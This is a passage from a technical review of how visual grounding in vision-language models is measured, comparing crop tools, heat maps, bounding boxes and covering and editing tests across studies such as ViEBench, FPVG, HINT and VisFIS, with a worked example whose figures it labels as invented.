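The last three models, by contrast, often detected that the crop was not the one they had requested and requested it again. In many cases they reached the limit of 12 requests without answering, as Mini-o3 did on 85% of the questions. Forcing an answer at that point recovered much, but not all, of the loss for the Qwen models.

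Even the forced-answer drop overstates how much the crops help. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 7 points higher with real crops than with no cropping, and it fell 18 points when the real crops were replaced with wrong ones. That put it 11 points below its accuracy with no cropping, so the wrong crops must have caused errors as well as removing evidence.

Wang and colleagues isolated single crops with a matched control. They stopped three of the models after a crop and measured the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one. Then they repeated this with a random crop after exactly the same text:

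visual evidence gain = difference after the real crop − difference after a random crop

For DeepEyes, the difference rose by 0.41 after real crops and by 0.36 after random ones, so nearly all of its gain in confidence was unrelated to what the crop showed. In one example, DeepEyes wrote before cropping that food handlers often wear rubber gloves. It then received pure noise, wrote that the glove was "indeed" flexible, and answered "rubber." For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.20 and 0.001, so the content of the crop accounted for almost all of the increase. Almost two thirds of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops came when it was already nearly certain of the right answer, and these added nothing. The rest raised the difference by an average of 0.55.

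Testing only DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner would thus have given a misleading picture of the whole class of models.

*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed the crops from training too. The study trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples of reasoning with tools. One copy received the crops from its tool calls and averaged 69.8% accuracy on six benchmarks. The other received only a note that the image had been skipped, and averaged 71.2%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the text a model writes before the crop arrives, which states where to look and what to look for.

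But their results also include the original model answering directly, without tools, and its average on the same six benchmarks works out to 73.9%. Neither copy improved on direct answering, so the experiment shows that the returned crops were unnecessary in a setting where tool use wasn't helping. It also covers just one base model and one training run of each kind.

### ViEBench and its four outcomes

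ViEBench (Li, Li and colleagues, January 2026) sorts responses by whether the answer is correct and where the model cropped the image. It has 200 high-resolution images, each with a multiple-choice question and a box that experts drew around the minimum evidence needed to answer it. Half of the questions ask about something visible, and the other half also require background knowledge or several steps of reasoning. On average, the evidence fills less than 1% of the image.

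A crop counts as grounded if this score is above 0.5:

crop score = area of overlap ÷ area of the smaller box

This is much more lenient than IoU, since a crop of the whole photograph scores 1. The rule is reasonable because a crop only has to bring the evidence into view, but crops that barely zoom in also pass.

| Reasoning questions | Right, good crop | Right, bad crop | Wrong, good crop | Wrong, bad crop |
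|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 27% | 33% | 13% | 27% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 40% | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| Mini-o3 | 47% | 11% | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56% | 17% | 13% | 15% |

More than half of DeepEyes' correct answers came with a bad crop, compared with about a fifth of Mini-o3's. Mini-o3 more often found the evidence but answered wrongly than DeepEyes did. Li and colleagues attribute such errors to weak reasoning, but their example looks more like a perceptual mistake. Pixel-Reasoner cropped a standing child almost perfectly but described the child as sitting.

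The shares appear to leave out questions on which a model made no crop. Thyme has the highest share of right answers with bad crops, 57%, but it cropped on only 7 of the 100 reasoning questions, so that share probably represents four answers.

Li and colleagues chose tiny evidence regions to force models to zoom, but the scores of models that can't zoom suggest that this only partly worked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 74% of the perception questions right without a cropping tool, against 73% for Mini-o3, which is built on it. A model that answers correctly after a bad crop may therefore have used the evidence in the full image, or it may have guessed correctly from the options.

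### Gains that come from the tool and gains that don't

A model usually becomes more accurate when researchers train it to crop, and it is tempting to credit the cropping. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested this by saving 21 versions of a model over the course of training and running each one both with and without the tool. They could then split the improvement:

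change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the gap between the two

The analysis covered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training in cropping, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. Across six sets of questions about fine detail, changes in the gap between results with and without the tool made up 30% of the total change for the first model and 22% for the second. The rest of the change also appeared without the tool.

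Those percentages count movement in either direction. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap between accuracy with and without the tool shrank during training, because accuracy without the tool rose faster. The tool was still useful to this model, and before training it had raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 61.2%.

A control run supports this reading. Ma and colleagues gave the models the same training but no tool, and these models were almost exactly as accurate as the tool-trained models were when tested without the tool. They scored 64.4% versus 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 67.8% versus 68.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

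Training made both models less likely to fail with the tool on questions they could answer without it, but it helped little on questions they could not answer without it. Two of the researchers examined 99 persistent failures in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had cropped the image. In 52 the crop was in the wrong place, in 37 it showed the evidence but the model still answered wrongly, and in 10 the target was still too small or unclear.

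When a crop turned a wrong answer into a correct one, reviewers judged the model's use of the crop reasonable in 93% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A crop is better evidence of grounding when the same model fails without it.

### Checking descriptions against the image

Many models never crop, but they do describe what they see as they reason. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, check these descriptions one step at a time. A judge model first writes its own detailed description of the image. It then splits the reasoning into steps and labels each one as perception ("the glove is blue") or reasoning ("so it is probably a food handler's glove"). Only the perception steps get a second label, for whether they match the image. The score is

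unfaithful perception rate = perception steps that don't match the image ÷ all perception steps

"Unfaithful" here means that a description is false, not that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reach its answer in some other way and write the reasoning to justify it.

To test the judges, two people labeled 300 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs on which steps were perception, but only 0.69 on whether those steps matched the image. The correlation on matching the image was 0.66 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.45 for LLaVA-NeXT. Uppaal and colleagues treat anything above 0.6 as acceptable. That level of agreement may be enough to compare models with very different rates, but it is weak support for ranking models whose rates differ by a point or two. Asking Claude to explain its labels lowered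 the correlation slightly.

They also used a judge to correct a model as it reasons. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet flags a false description, the model has to rewrite that step before continuing. On MMVP, a perception benchmark, this cut the unfaithful perception rate of ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 8.4% to 1.7% and raised its accuracy from 35.0% to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker, the rate fell almost as far, to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so more truthful descriptions don't guarantee better answers. The 1.7% figure may be too low, because one Claude model flagged the errors and a closely related one did the scoring.

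A low error rate per step can still mean that most explanations contain an error. At 8.4% per step, 58% of explanations with ten perception steps would include at least one error if errors were independent. This may partly explain why, in Dahiya and Saini's *Beyond Answer Correctness*, 87.1% of a model's correct answers on 200 chart questions came with an explanation that made claims the chart didn't support. Training aimed at this problem reduced the share to 35.7%.

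A true description doesn't have to come from looking at the image, since models can write fluent descriptions of images they never received, and some details will be right by luck. The answer also doesn't always depend on the description before it. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in DeepEyes' reasoning, the model still answered about 76% of the V* questions correctly.

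## Why do the measures disagree with one another?

Two studies can get different results because they used different models or pictures. A few studies rule out that explanation by applying several measures to the same model and questions, and the measures still disagree.

While checking FPVG, their test that shows a model only the relevant objects and then only irrelevant ones, Reich and colleagues ranked the objects in each GQA picture by importance to one model, UpDn. They used attention, Grad-CAM and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out deletes one object at a time and records how far the score of the original answer falls. For a question with five relevant objects, they counted how many were in each method's top five.

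| Share of relevant objects ranked at the top | Questions that passed FPVG | Questions that failed FPVG |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9% | 26.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4% | 8.5% |
| Leave-one-out | 29.8% | 16.0% |

A random ranking would score about 5%, since about 5 of the 91 objects in an average list were relevant. Judging by Grad-CAM alone, UpDn hardly used the evidence even on the questions that passed, whereas judging by attention, it mostly did. All three methods ranked relevant objects higher on the questions that passed, but the size of the difference varied.

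The table can't show which method is right, because it measures how closely each ranking matches the annotations. Reich and colleagues cite earlier experiments, also with UpDn on GQA, in which attention and leave-one-out were the most faithful methods, yet those two are 31 points apart in this table.

### Right attention, wrong box

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, compared a model's attention with the box it wrote. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B with a cropping tool, and Pixel-Reasoner, on V*'s questions about small details. They kept only the questions where the model answered wrongly and its box almost completely missed the target (IoU below 0.1). In the middle layers, attention was stronger in the correct region than in the wrong box, but in the late layers, which produce the coordinate digits, it was stronger in the wrong box.

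Heat maps from two layers could therefore support opposite conclusions about the same reply. No single layer is a safe choice, because on another dataset the layer of Qwen3-VL-8B that most often gave the evidence its strongest attention did so for only 19.3% of the questions. The choice of words also matters, since attention from a short phrase describing what to look for was more concentrated on the target than attention from the question itself.

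Wu and colleagues selected only questions the model got wrong, so their comparison can't show how often attention and boxes diverge. It also doesn't show that attention to the correct region helped the model.

Juanico (2026), in *Readout ≠ Recovery*, looked for a cause inside the model. Qwen3-VL-4B represents its state at each step as a list of 2,560 numbers. Juanico ranked these numbers by how much they contributed to box coordinates, and separately by how consistently they shifted when a plain patch hid the object. Juanico then disturbed the top half of each ranking at different layers, with the picture intact, and measured how many objects the model still located. The undisturbed model located almost 60%.

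| Change in share of objects located | Layer 21 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing numbers that help write coordinates | 0 points | −17 points |
| Disturbing numbers that shift when the object is hidden | −34 points | 0 points |

The numbers that respond to visual evidence and the numbers that produce the box thus matter at different stages, so a fault in one need not affect the other. A second experiment gives weaker support for this separation. Juanico hid the object, then restored 500 of the numbers to their values for the intact picture. Restoring numbers chosen by either ranking recovered about 11% of the lost performance, compared with 9% for 500 random numbers. Juanico also tested only locating objects, not answering questions about them.

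### Do heat maps agree with one another?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found similar disagreements in older image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They made heat maps for a small network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, using four heat-map methods and an edge detector as a baseline. For one score, they started by replacing the pixels the map ranked as most important, so the network's confidence should fall quickly if the map is good. For another, they started with the least important pixels, so confidence should fall slowly.

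These two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best on the second score. Changing the replacement color from an average color to random colors also changed which method ranked highest when the most important pixels were replaced first.

Some of this disagreement comes from the pictures rather than the maps. For SHAP, a Shapley-style method, the two drops in confidence correlated at 0.77 across pictures, although a good map should make one large and the other small. The network probably loses confidence easily on some pictures, whichever pixels change. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not a general law.

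Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared the maps directly. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole segments, ranked the segments similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement. That seems likely, but LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unit size. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into conflicting explanations at work.

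Later work mostly confirms these findings for vision-language models. The most direct evidence comes from *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested models on chest X-rays. For the base version of MedGemma-4B, the map's highest point was inside the radiologist's outline in 7% of cases with raw attention, 12% with a method related to Grad-CAM, and 0.3% with a method that combines attention across layers. Weighting attention by gradients raised the figure to roughly 40–50%, depending on the model version.

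Another test covered each of 256 image patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. The correlation between a patch's attention and this fall was −0.10 on one dataset and +0.06 on another, so attention was a poor guide to which patches mattered. Counting shifts in either direction, instead of only falls, changed the −0.10 to −0.26 for the same model.

The measures partly agree. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) graded eight methods with four scores computed by gradually covering or uncovering the input. On correctly answered questions from MMStar, the same method came first on all four scores and the same two came last. The order of the other five varied, and one of them was second on two scores but fourth and fifth on the others. These four scores are similar, so they should agree more than a heat map and a written box do.

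### The tests measure different things

One cause of disagreement is that a model can improve on one test without changing what another test measures. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) gave models captions of 1,000 pictures and checked whether attention from each word, such as "belt," peaked on the right part of the picture. It did so 34.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 35.0% of the time for a version with extra training in explicitly locating things. Such training could make a model's bounding boxes much better while barely changing its attention heat maps.

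Two scores can rank models differently when they grade the same maps. InternVL3.5-38B beat the 14-billion-parameter version on how often the map's peak was in the right place, by 38.7% to 38.0%, but the smaller model won on average precision, which grades the whole map, by 31.2 to 30.0. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), some methods highlighted nearly all of the evidence along with a great deal else, so they would do well on a score that counts only how much of the evidence a map covers. Scores based on edits can also disagree. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate but a modest pair accuracy.

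Experiments that all seem to test whether attention matters can also measure different things. *When Does Multimodal AI Help?* (2026) found that, on a task about satellite signals, covering the regions with the most attention changed the model's text 18% of the time, compared with 17% for random regions. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (2026) kept the pictures unchanged but made models spread their attention evenly over them, which erased most or all of the accuracy they had gained from worked examples. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed and a model may be able to do without the pixels in one region yet still need to select among regions.

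### The evidence is redundant

A picture often shows the answer more than once, as when a shop window reflects a hydrant. Suppose a model asked for the hydrant's color outputs "red" with a probability of 0.9 when the hydrant, its reflection or both are visible, and 0.3 when neither is.

| Test | Effect credited to the hydrant |
|---|---|
| Cover only the hydrant | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Start with both hidden, then reveal the hydrant | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
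| Shapley-style average of the two | 0.3 |

All three numbers correctly describe the same model. Covering only the hydrant tests whether the model needs it when the reflection is visible, while revealing only the hydrant tests whether the hydrant is enough on its own. The zero does not show that the model ignored the hydrant.

Redundancy may also explain part of the gap between attention and leave-one-out for UpDn. The detection program often draws several overlapping boxes around one object. Deleting one box leaves others that still show the object, so the answer's score may barely fall, even when attention is high on all of them. Similarly, covering one of 256 patches on an X-ray hides only a small piece of an enlarged heart, which may partly explain the low correlations that Sadanandan and Behzadan found.

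### The output format adds errors

A model may use the right evidence but mark it badly. *UGround* (2025) describes a segmentation model that usually identifies the object the user means but draws masks that have holes, are slightly misplaced, or spill onto the background. In *GAVEL* (2026), where models must find errors in captions, some models correctly identified the erroneous phrase but drew an imprecise box. Others drew a plausible box but gave a partly incorrect explanation. GPT-5 mini tended to draw boxes that were too large.

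Sometimes a model's reply contains no usable box to score. When Juanico hid the object, only 62% of the model's replies contained coordinates that a program could read. Restoring any 500 of the model's internal numbers, whether or not they ranked highly, raised this to about 97%. A score that counts unreadable replies as misses therefore does not distinguish a failure to locate the object from a failure to give coordinates in the right format.

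Models in the "Waldo" study struggled to find described objects even when they did not have to write a location, so the format does not explain every failure.

### The evidence region is disputed

Scores on location tests also depend on how the reference regions were made. VQA-HAT, the dataset from Das and colleagues' experiment with blurred pictures, records what people chose to sharpen, while GQA's regions come from a program. To answer a question about the hydrant's color, a person might sharpen only a patch of its barrel, but GQA would supply a box around the whole hydrant. A model that marked exactly that patch would score poorly against GQA's box.

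In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) applied FPVG with both kinds of region. They found that 29% of UpDn's correct answers passed on a test built from GQA, compared with 22% on one built from VQA-HAT. The pictures, questions and training data also differed, so the regions may explain little of this gap. The paper also cites earlier evidence that annotation quality and question type affect which regions count as relevant.

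Questions with several valid answers cause another problem. Both "hydrant" and "mailbox" may be right answers to "What is at the curb?", and each has its own evidence. A model that answers "mailbox" and marks the mailbox perfectly gets an IoU of zero if the annotators marked only the hydrant. Dependence tests have a similar weakness. A model that switches from "man" to "person" when only the relevant objects remain fails FPVG, even though both answers are true.

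A question about something absent, such as a dog in a street with no dog, may have no evidence region, although one could argue that the whole picture is the evidence for "no". Tests treat these questions in incompatible ways. VISTAQA gives full credit for marking nothing, while the aerial-image test by Guo and colleagues leaves such questions out. A heat map always has a highest point, so a pointing game would have to count a miss, skip the question, or use a threshold as Selvaraju and colleagues did.

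Which questions FPVG scores depends on the object detector, because FPVG skips any question for which the detector finds no relevant object or no irrelevant one. Reich and colleagues could test about 114,000 of GQA's 132,000 validation questions with one detector and 110,000 with another.

### One hundred correct answers, four pass rates

Suppose a model correctly answers 100 questions about the colors of hydrants, and we somehow know how it got each answer. Four tests grade the same 100 answers:

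- The heat map passes if its highest point is on the hydrant.
- The box passes if its IoU with the annotators' box is at least 0.5.
- The covering test passes if the answer changes when the hydrant is black but not when an equal area elsewhere is black.
- The editing test passes if the model names the new color after someone recolors the hydrant.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| How the model got its answer | Answers | Heat map | Box | Covering | Editing |
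|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the hydrant, with no other way to get it | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 47 |
| From the hydrant, but it would guess the same color if the hydrant were hidden | 20 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 18 |
| From habit, without using the picture | 20 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| From a car of the same color | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **55** | **80** | **50** | **65** |

The model based 70 of its 100 answers on the hydrant, and none of the tests gives that figure. The box test gives 80 because this model can usually find a hydrant when asked, whatever it based its answer on. Of the 80 answers that pass, 56 were based on the hydrant. That is 70%, the same share as among all 100 answers, so in this example an answer that passes the box test is no more likely to be grounded than any other.

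The heat map does slightly better, since 42 of the 55 answers it passes (76%) were based on the hydrant. The model attends to the hydrant partly because the question mentions it, so 12 answers from habit also pass.

Every answer that passes the covering test is grounded, but the test misses the 20 cases where the model read the color and would have guessed it anyway. Editing catches most of those, because a guess based on habit won't match the new color. But editing misses five grounded answers because the model misreads the recolored hydrant.

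Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual answers. The heat map passes 55 of the 100 answers and the covering test passes 50, but only 30 pass both. The two tests agree on 55 answers, slightly more than the 50 expected if they were unrelated.

### Measurement error or information about the model?

One way to test whether a disagreement comes from measurement error or from the model is to change something that shouldn't affect how the model reached its original answer, such as the color of the cover, the layer used for the heat map, the format of the mark or the person who drew the region. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably a measurement error. If it persists through several such changes, it more likely reflects the model.

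In the invented example, 14 grounded answers fail the box test because the model drew a poor box. These are measurement errors, and accepting a point instead of a box might remove most of them. The 24 ungrounded answers with good boxes are informative because they show that the model can find the hydrant without using it to answer. The 20 grounded answers that fail the covering test are also informative because they show that the model used the hydrant but didn't need it. They become errors only if someone reports that the model didn't use the hydrant.

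The following table gives likely explanations for some common patterns and a test that could help separate them.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Good box, but the answer survives both covering and editing | Habit, or evidence elsewhere in the picture | Remove the picture, then cover other objects one at a time |
| Bad box, but the answer follows the edit | Trouble with the format, or a disputed region | Ask for a point or a numbered region, and have someone else mark the evidence |
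| Answer survives covering but follows the edit | Redundant evidence, or a lucky guess when the object is hidden | Cover every copy of the evidence, and use objects with unusual colors |
| Answer changes equally often when an irrelevant region is covered | General damage to the picture, or unstable answers | Try other covers and several control regions, and repeat the original question |
| Heat map misses the evidence, but the answer follows the edit | A misleading map, or the wrong layer | Cover the highlighted area, and make maps with other layers and methods |
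| Heat map highlights another object, and covering that object changes the answer | Reliance on the wrong evidence | Edit that object and see whether the answer follows it |
| Heat map and box are both right, but the answer is wrong | Misread evidence, or a language prior | Enlarge the evidence and ask again |
| Answer changes after the edit, but to something wrong | Misread evidence, a faulty edit, or unstable answers | Have people check the edit, then edit something irrelevant |

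Sadanandan and Behzadan tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, by covering the regions radiologists had boxed and, for comparison, random regions of the same size. On one dataset, covering the boxes had a much larger effect, whether the cover was gray or blurred, so the gray color can't explain the difference. On another dataset, the two effects were nearly the same. They conclude that the model is grounded only on images whose annotations match its style. The boxes in the second dataset may also be a poorer record of the evidence. Having the same radiologists mark both datasets could test this.

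## Do better grounded models answer more accurately?

This question has three versions. Are a model's grounded answers right more often than its other answers? Do models that ground more of their answers score higher? And does training a model to use the right evidence make it more accurate? A yes to one doesn't settle the others. For example, large, clear objects may be easier to use as evidence and also easier to answer questions about. Grounded answers would then be right more often even if training for grounding had no effect on accuracy.

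### Grounded answers when the usual answer is wrong

Reich and colleagues compared accuracy on questions that passed and failed FPVG, their test of whether an answer depends on the relevant objects. They used GQA-101k, which has two test sets. In the ordinary one, the common answers to each type of question are the same as in training. In the shifted one they differ, so a model that falls back on the common training answers is often wrong.

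| Correct answers per incorrect answer | Passed, ordinary test | Passed, shifted test | Failed, ordinary test | Failed, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 1.35 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| MAC | 1.44 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| MMN | 1.91 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| VLR | 1.91 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

For UpDn, these ratios mean that on the ordinary test, 57% of the answers that passed were right, compared with 53% of those that failed. The gap was wider on the shifted test, at 44% compared with 30%. For VLR, the symbolic system, the gap hardly changed between the tests.

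This is an association, because nobody changed whether an answer was grounded and measured the effect on its accuracy. The questions that pass may be easier. FPVG can also produce part of the pattern by itself. Suppose every hydrant is red or yellow, and a model examines each one equally carefully, reads the color correctly 80% of the time, and says "red" when it can't tell. Hiding the hydrant also makes it say "red," so all its "red" answers fail FPVG and its "yellow" answers pass. If 90% of the hydrants are red, 98% of these failing answers are right. If only 20% are red, 56% are right, even though the model uses the pictures in the same way.

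In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) studied the same relationship using explanations. For 4 million predictions by versions of UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, they scored each explanation on plausibility (how well it matched the human evidence) and faithfulness. Among the most faithful explanations, about 90% of answers were right when plausibility was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among the least faithful, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy. This may be one reason attention on the right region predicts correct answers in some studies but not in others.

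*LOCUS* (2026) reports the same association in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. When the model answered V*'s questions about an object's attributes correctly, its boxes had a higher average IoU than when it answered wrongly. Object size could explain some of this, since a larger object is easier to box and to describe.

### Comparing one model with another

A model can ground fewer answers than another and still be more accurate. On the shifted half of GQA-101k, MMN scored 36.5% and UpDn 30.8%, although MMN passed FPVG on slightly fewer questions (17.9% against 19.3%). The ratios in the table show that MMN benefited more than UpDn from the evidence when it used it. The most accurate model in the FPVG comparison on ordinary GQA was also far from the best grounded.

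The strongest claim in the other direction comes from Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They tested eight models, from the small CLIP-ViL to GPT-4o, on questions about videos (STAR), navigation through buildings (R2R) and household tasks (TEACh). Each model wrote out its reasoning, and programs that detect objects and actions checked its visual claims. The study has four measures:

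- The step grounding rate is the share of visual claims in a step that the programs confirm, averaged over steps.
- The hallucination rate is the share of steps with at least one unsupported claim.
- The temporal consistency score gives credit when a model keeps its description of a stable scene or revises it for a good reason.
- The visual reliance score divides the fall in the grounding rate after relevant changes to the video by the fall after irrelevant ones, adjusting for the size of the changes.

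The researchers then tested the models on unfamiliar buildings, objects and recipes. The step grounding rate on familiar material correlated at 0.83 with how well accuracy held up. They call this a "behavioral law" and report a correlation of 0.68 after controlling for ordinary accuracy.

Eight models are too few to establish a general rule. The 24 points in the correlation come from testing the same eight models on three benchmarks, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. If each model counts once, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.30 to 0.97.

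It is also hard to separate grounding from general ability in these data. Accuracy and the step grounding rate rank the eight models in the same order on all three benchmarks. On STAR, their correlation is 0.99, calculated from the published scores. Accuracy predicts the size of a model's drop on unfamiliar videos almost as well as grounding does (0.98 against 0.99). Rahman and colleagues report a lower figure for STAR, 0.81, so they may have defined retention differently.

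They also write that whenever two models were within a point of each other in accuracy, the better grounded one lost less on unfamiliar material. Their tables contain a counterexample on every benchmark. Video-LLaVA and InternVL2-7B are always within a point of each other, but InternVL2-7B, which always has the higher grounding rate, loses slightly more each time. On STAR, it lost 8.9 points and Video-LLaVA lost 8.6.

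Another problem is that the grounding rate is itself a kind of accuracy score, since it measures whether descriptions are true. A model that recognizes more objects will therefore do better on both grounding and answer accuracy. In the study, changing the video lowered the grounding rate by 18.2%, while rewording the question lowered it by 3.1%, which is evidence that the descriptions respond to the video. But even when a description follows the video, the model's answer may not depend on it.

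Ying and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea, with about 100 trained versions of UpDn on CLEVR-XAI. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted questions. Adding three grounding measures lowered the correlation to 0.852, so they contributed nothing useful. The best of the three, accuracy with only the relevant objects visible, had a correlation of 0.333 on its own. These results make the claim of a general law look premature, although they come from versions of one old model, and a comparison of very different models could give a different result.

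### Random regions worked as well as relevant ones

Around 2019, results from two methods suggested that training for grounding raises accuracy. HINT trains a model so that its answers are most sensitive to the regions people consider important, with sensitivity measured by gradients. SCR penalizes a model when a correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one. Both raised UpDn's accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CPv2, a version of VQA v2 in which the distribution of answers differs between training and test.

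*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with the wrong regions. One version reversed the human importance scores, so the model learned to favor what people had ignored. Another used random scores, and a third used new random scores on each pass through the data.

| UpDn's accuracy | Shifted training set | Shifted test | Ordinary VQA v2 |
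|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, new random regions each pass | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Pushing all answer scores toward zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

SCR gave the same result, with 49.1% accuracy for relevant regions and 49.2% for irrelevant ones. The versions of each method also agreed on about 90% or more of the questions in whether they answered correctly.

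Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularization, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. UpDn normally learns the usual answer to each type of question. An extra objective that conflicts with learning the training answers makes the model rely less on those usual answers, whichever image regions the objective favors. This raises accuracy on VQA-CPv2, where the usual answers are misleading, but lowers it on ordinary VQA v2, where they are useful.

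The last row of the table shows a test of this account. The model was trained normally, but with an added penalty that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero on a fixed 1% of the data. The penalty contains no information about images, yet it raised accuracy on the shifted test as much as HINT did.

A correct answer counted as badly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant regions. By this measure, 70% of correct answers were badly grounded after HINT and 80% after SCR, even with training on the relevant regions. The rates were higher still after training on the wrong regions. Training on the relevant regions therefore gave better grounding by this measure than training on the wrong ones, but no better accuracy.

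That count relies on gradients, which HINT and SCR directly train, so it may overstate how much both methods improve grounding. Measured with FPVG, HINT seems to have changed grounding little. On GQA, Reich and colleagues found that it raised UpDn's pass rate from 25.4% to 26.0% and left accuracy at about 55.5%. HINT may therefore have failed to raise accuracy because it barely improved grounding, which would leave open whether better grounding helps.

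### VisFIS and the random control

Ying and colleagues designed VisFIS in response to this criticism. It trains a model to answer correctly from the important objects alone, to be uncertain when it has only unimportant ones, to give unimportant objects no weight, and to have gradients that match human judgments of importance.

| UpDn's accuracy | CLEVR-XAI, ordinary | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA-101k, ordinary | GQA-101k, shifted |
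|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 71.4% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| VisFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| VisFIS with random regions | 69.7% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 29.9% |

Training with random regions made the model perform worse than normal training did. That alone is weaker evidence than it looks, since random labels sometimes train the model to be uncertain even when it has the evidence it needs. VisFIS's gains on the ordinary tests are more convincing, because forgetting the usual answers would have lowered accuracy there.

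Part of the benefit doesn't require knowing which objects matter. Training on random subsets of the objects, with no human labels, raised shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI to 39.1%, about a third of VisFIS's gain. The benefit was smaller for LXMERT, a stronger model, whose accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

The more accurate model had less plausible explanations. The correlation between UpDn's heat maps and human importance scores fell from about 0.29 with normal training to 0.23 with VisFIS. A tester who judged grounding by how closely the heat maps matched human scores would therefore have preferred the less accurate model.

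VisFIS did raise UpDn's FPVG pass rate on the ordinary half of GQA-101k, from 17.5% to 25.1%. But better grounding as FPVG measures it can't explain all of the gain in accuracy, because some of that gain came on questions that still failed FPVG, where the share of correct answers rose from about 53% to 55%.

### What a benchmark needs for grounding to matter

Some of these disputes come from tests that don't require grounding. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz argue that on an ideal test, a correct answer requires both good grounding and good reasoning. On such a test, accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of grounded answers, and almost no correct answers should fail FPVG. Grounding can still improve without raising accuracy if the model reasons badly about what it found.

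Existing shifted tests fall far short of this ideal. On one built from GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, and two thirds of those correct answers failed FPVG. That fraction overstates how often UpDn guessed, since FPVG also fails a model that reads the right color but would have guessed it anyway. Even so, a model can do fairly well on these tests without much grounding.

The GQA-AUG test starts from questions whose answer is the name of an object, such as "cat." It swaps in up to ten other names from the same category, such as "dog," and changes the object's description in the model's input to match. The question stays the same, so a habitual answer is nearly always wrong. Models answered only about 4% to 6% of all questions correctly while failing the FPVG grounding check.

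The table shows results for four models trained with Infusion, a method that corrects the training input so that it always describes the relevant objects accurately.

| Accuracy | Original questions, normal training | Original questions, Infusion | Altered questions, normal training | Altered questions, Infusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1% | 41.7% | 16.3% | 64.4% |
| LXMERT | 42.0% | 42.2% | 13.8% | 58.7% |
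| MMN | 43.1% | 43.8% | 21.1% | 59.9% |
| MAC | 40.4% | 40.8% | 15.8% | 63.9% |

The same change in training raised accuracy by less than 2 points on the original questions and by 39 to 48 points on the altered ones. FPVG pass rates on the altered questions also rose, from 27% to 66% for UpDn.

However, the altered questions also always have correct evidence in the input, whereas the original questions rely on an object detector that makes mistakes. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that this problem leads studies across the field to underestimate these methods, because the relevant content is often missing from the model's input. The models in GQA-AUG also receive lists of words, such as an object's name and color, instead of pixels, so the results may show larger effects than a test with real photographs would.

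### Boxes and crops in medical images

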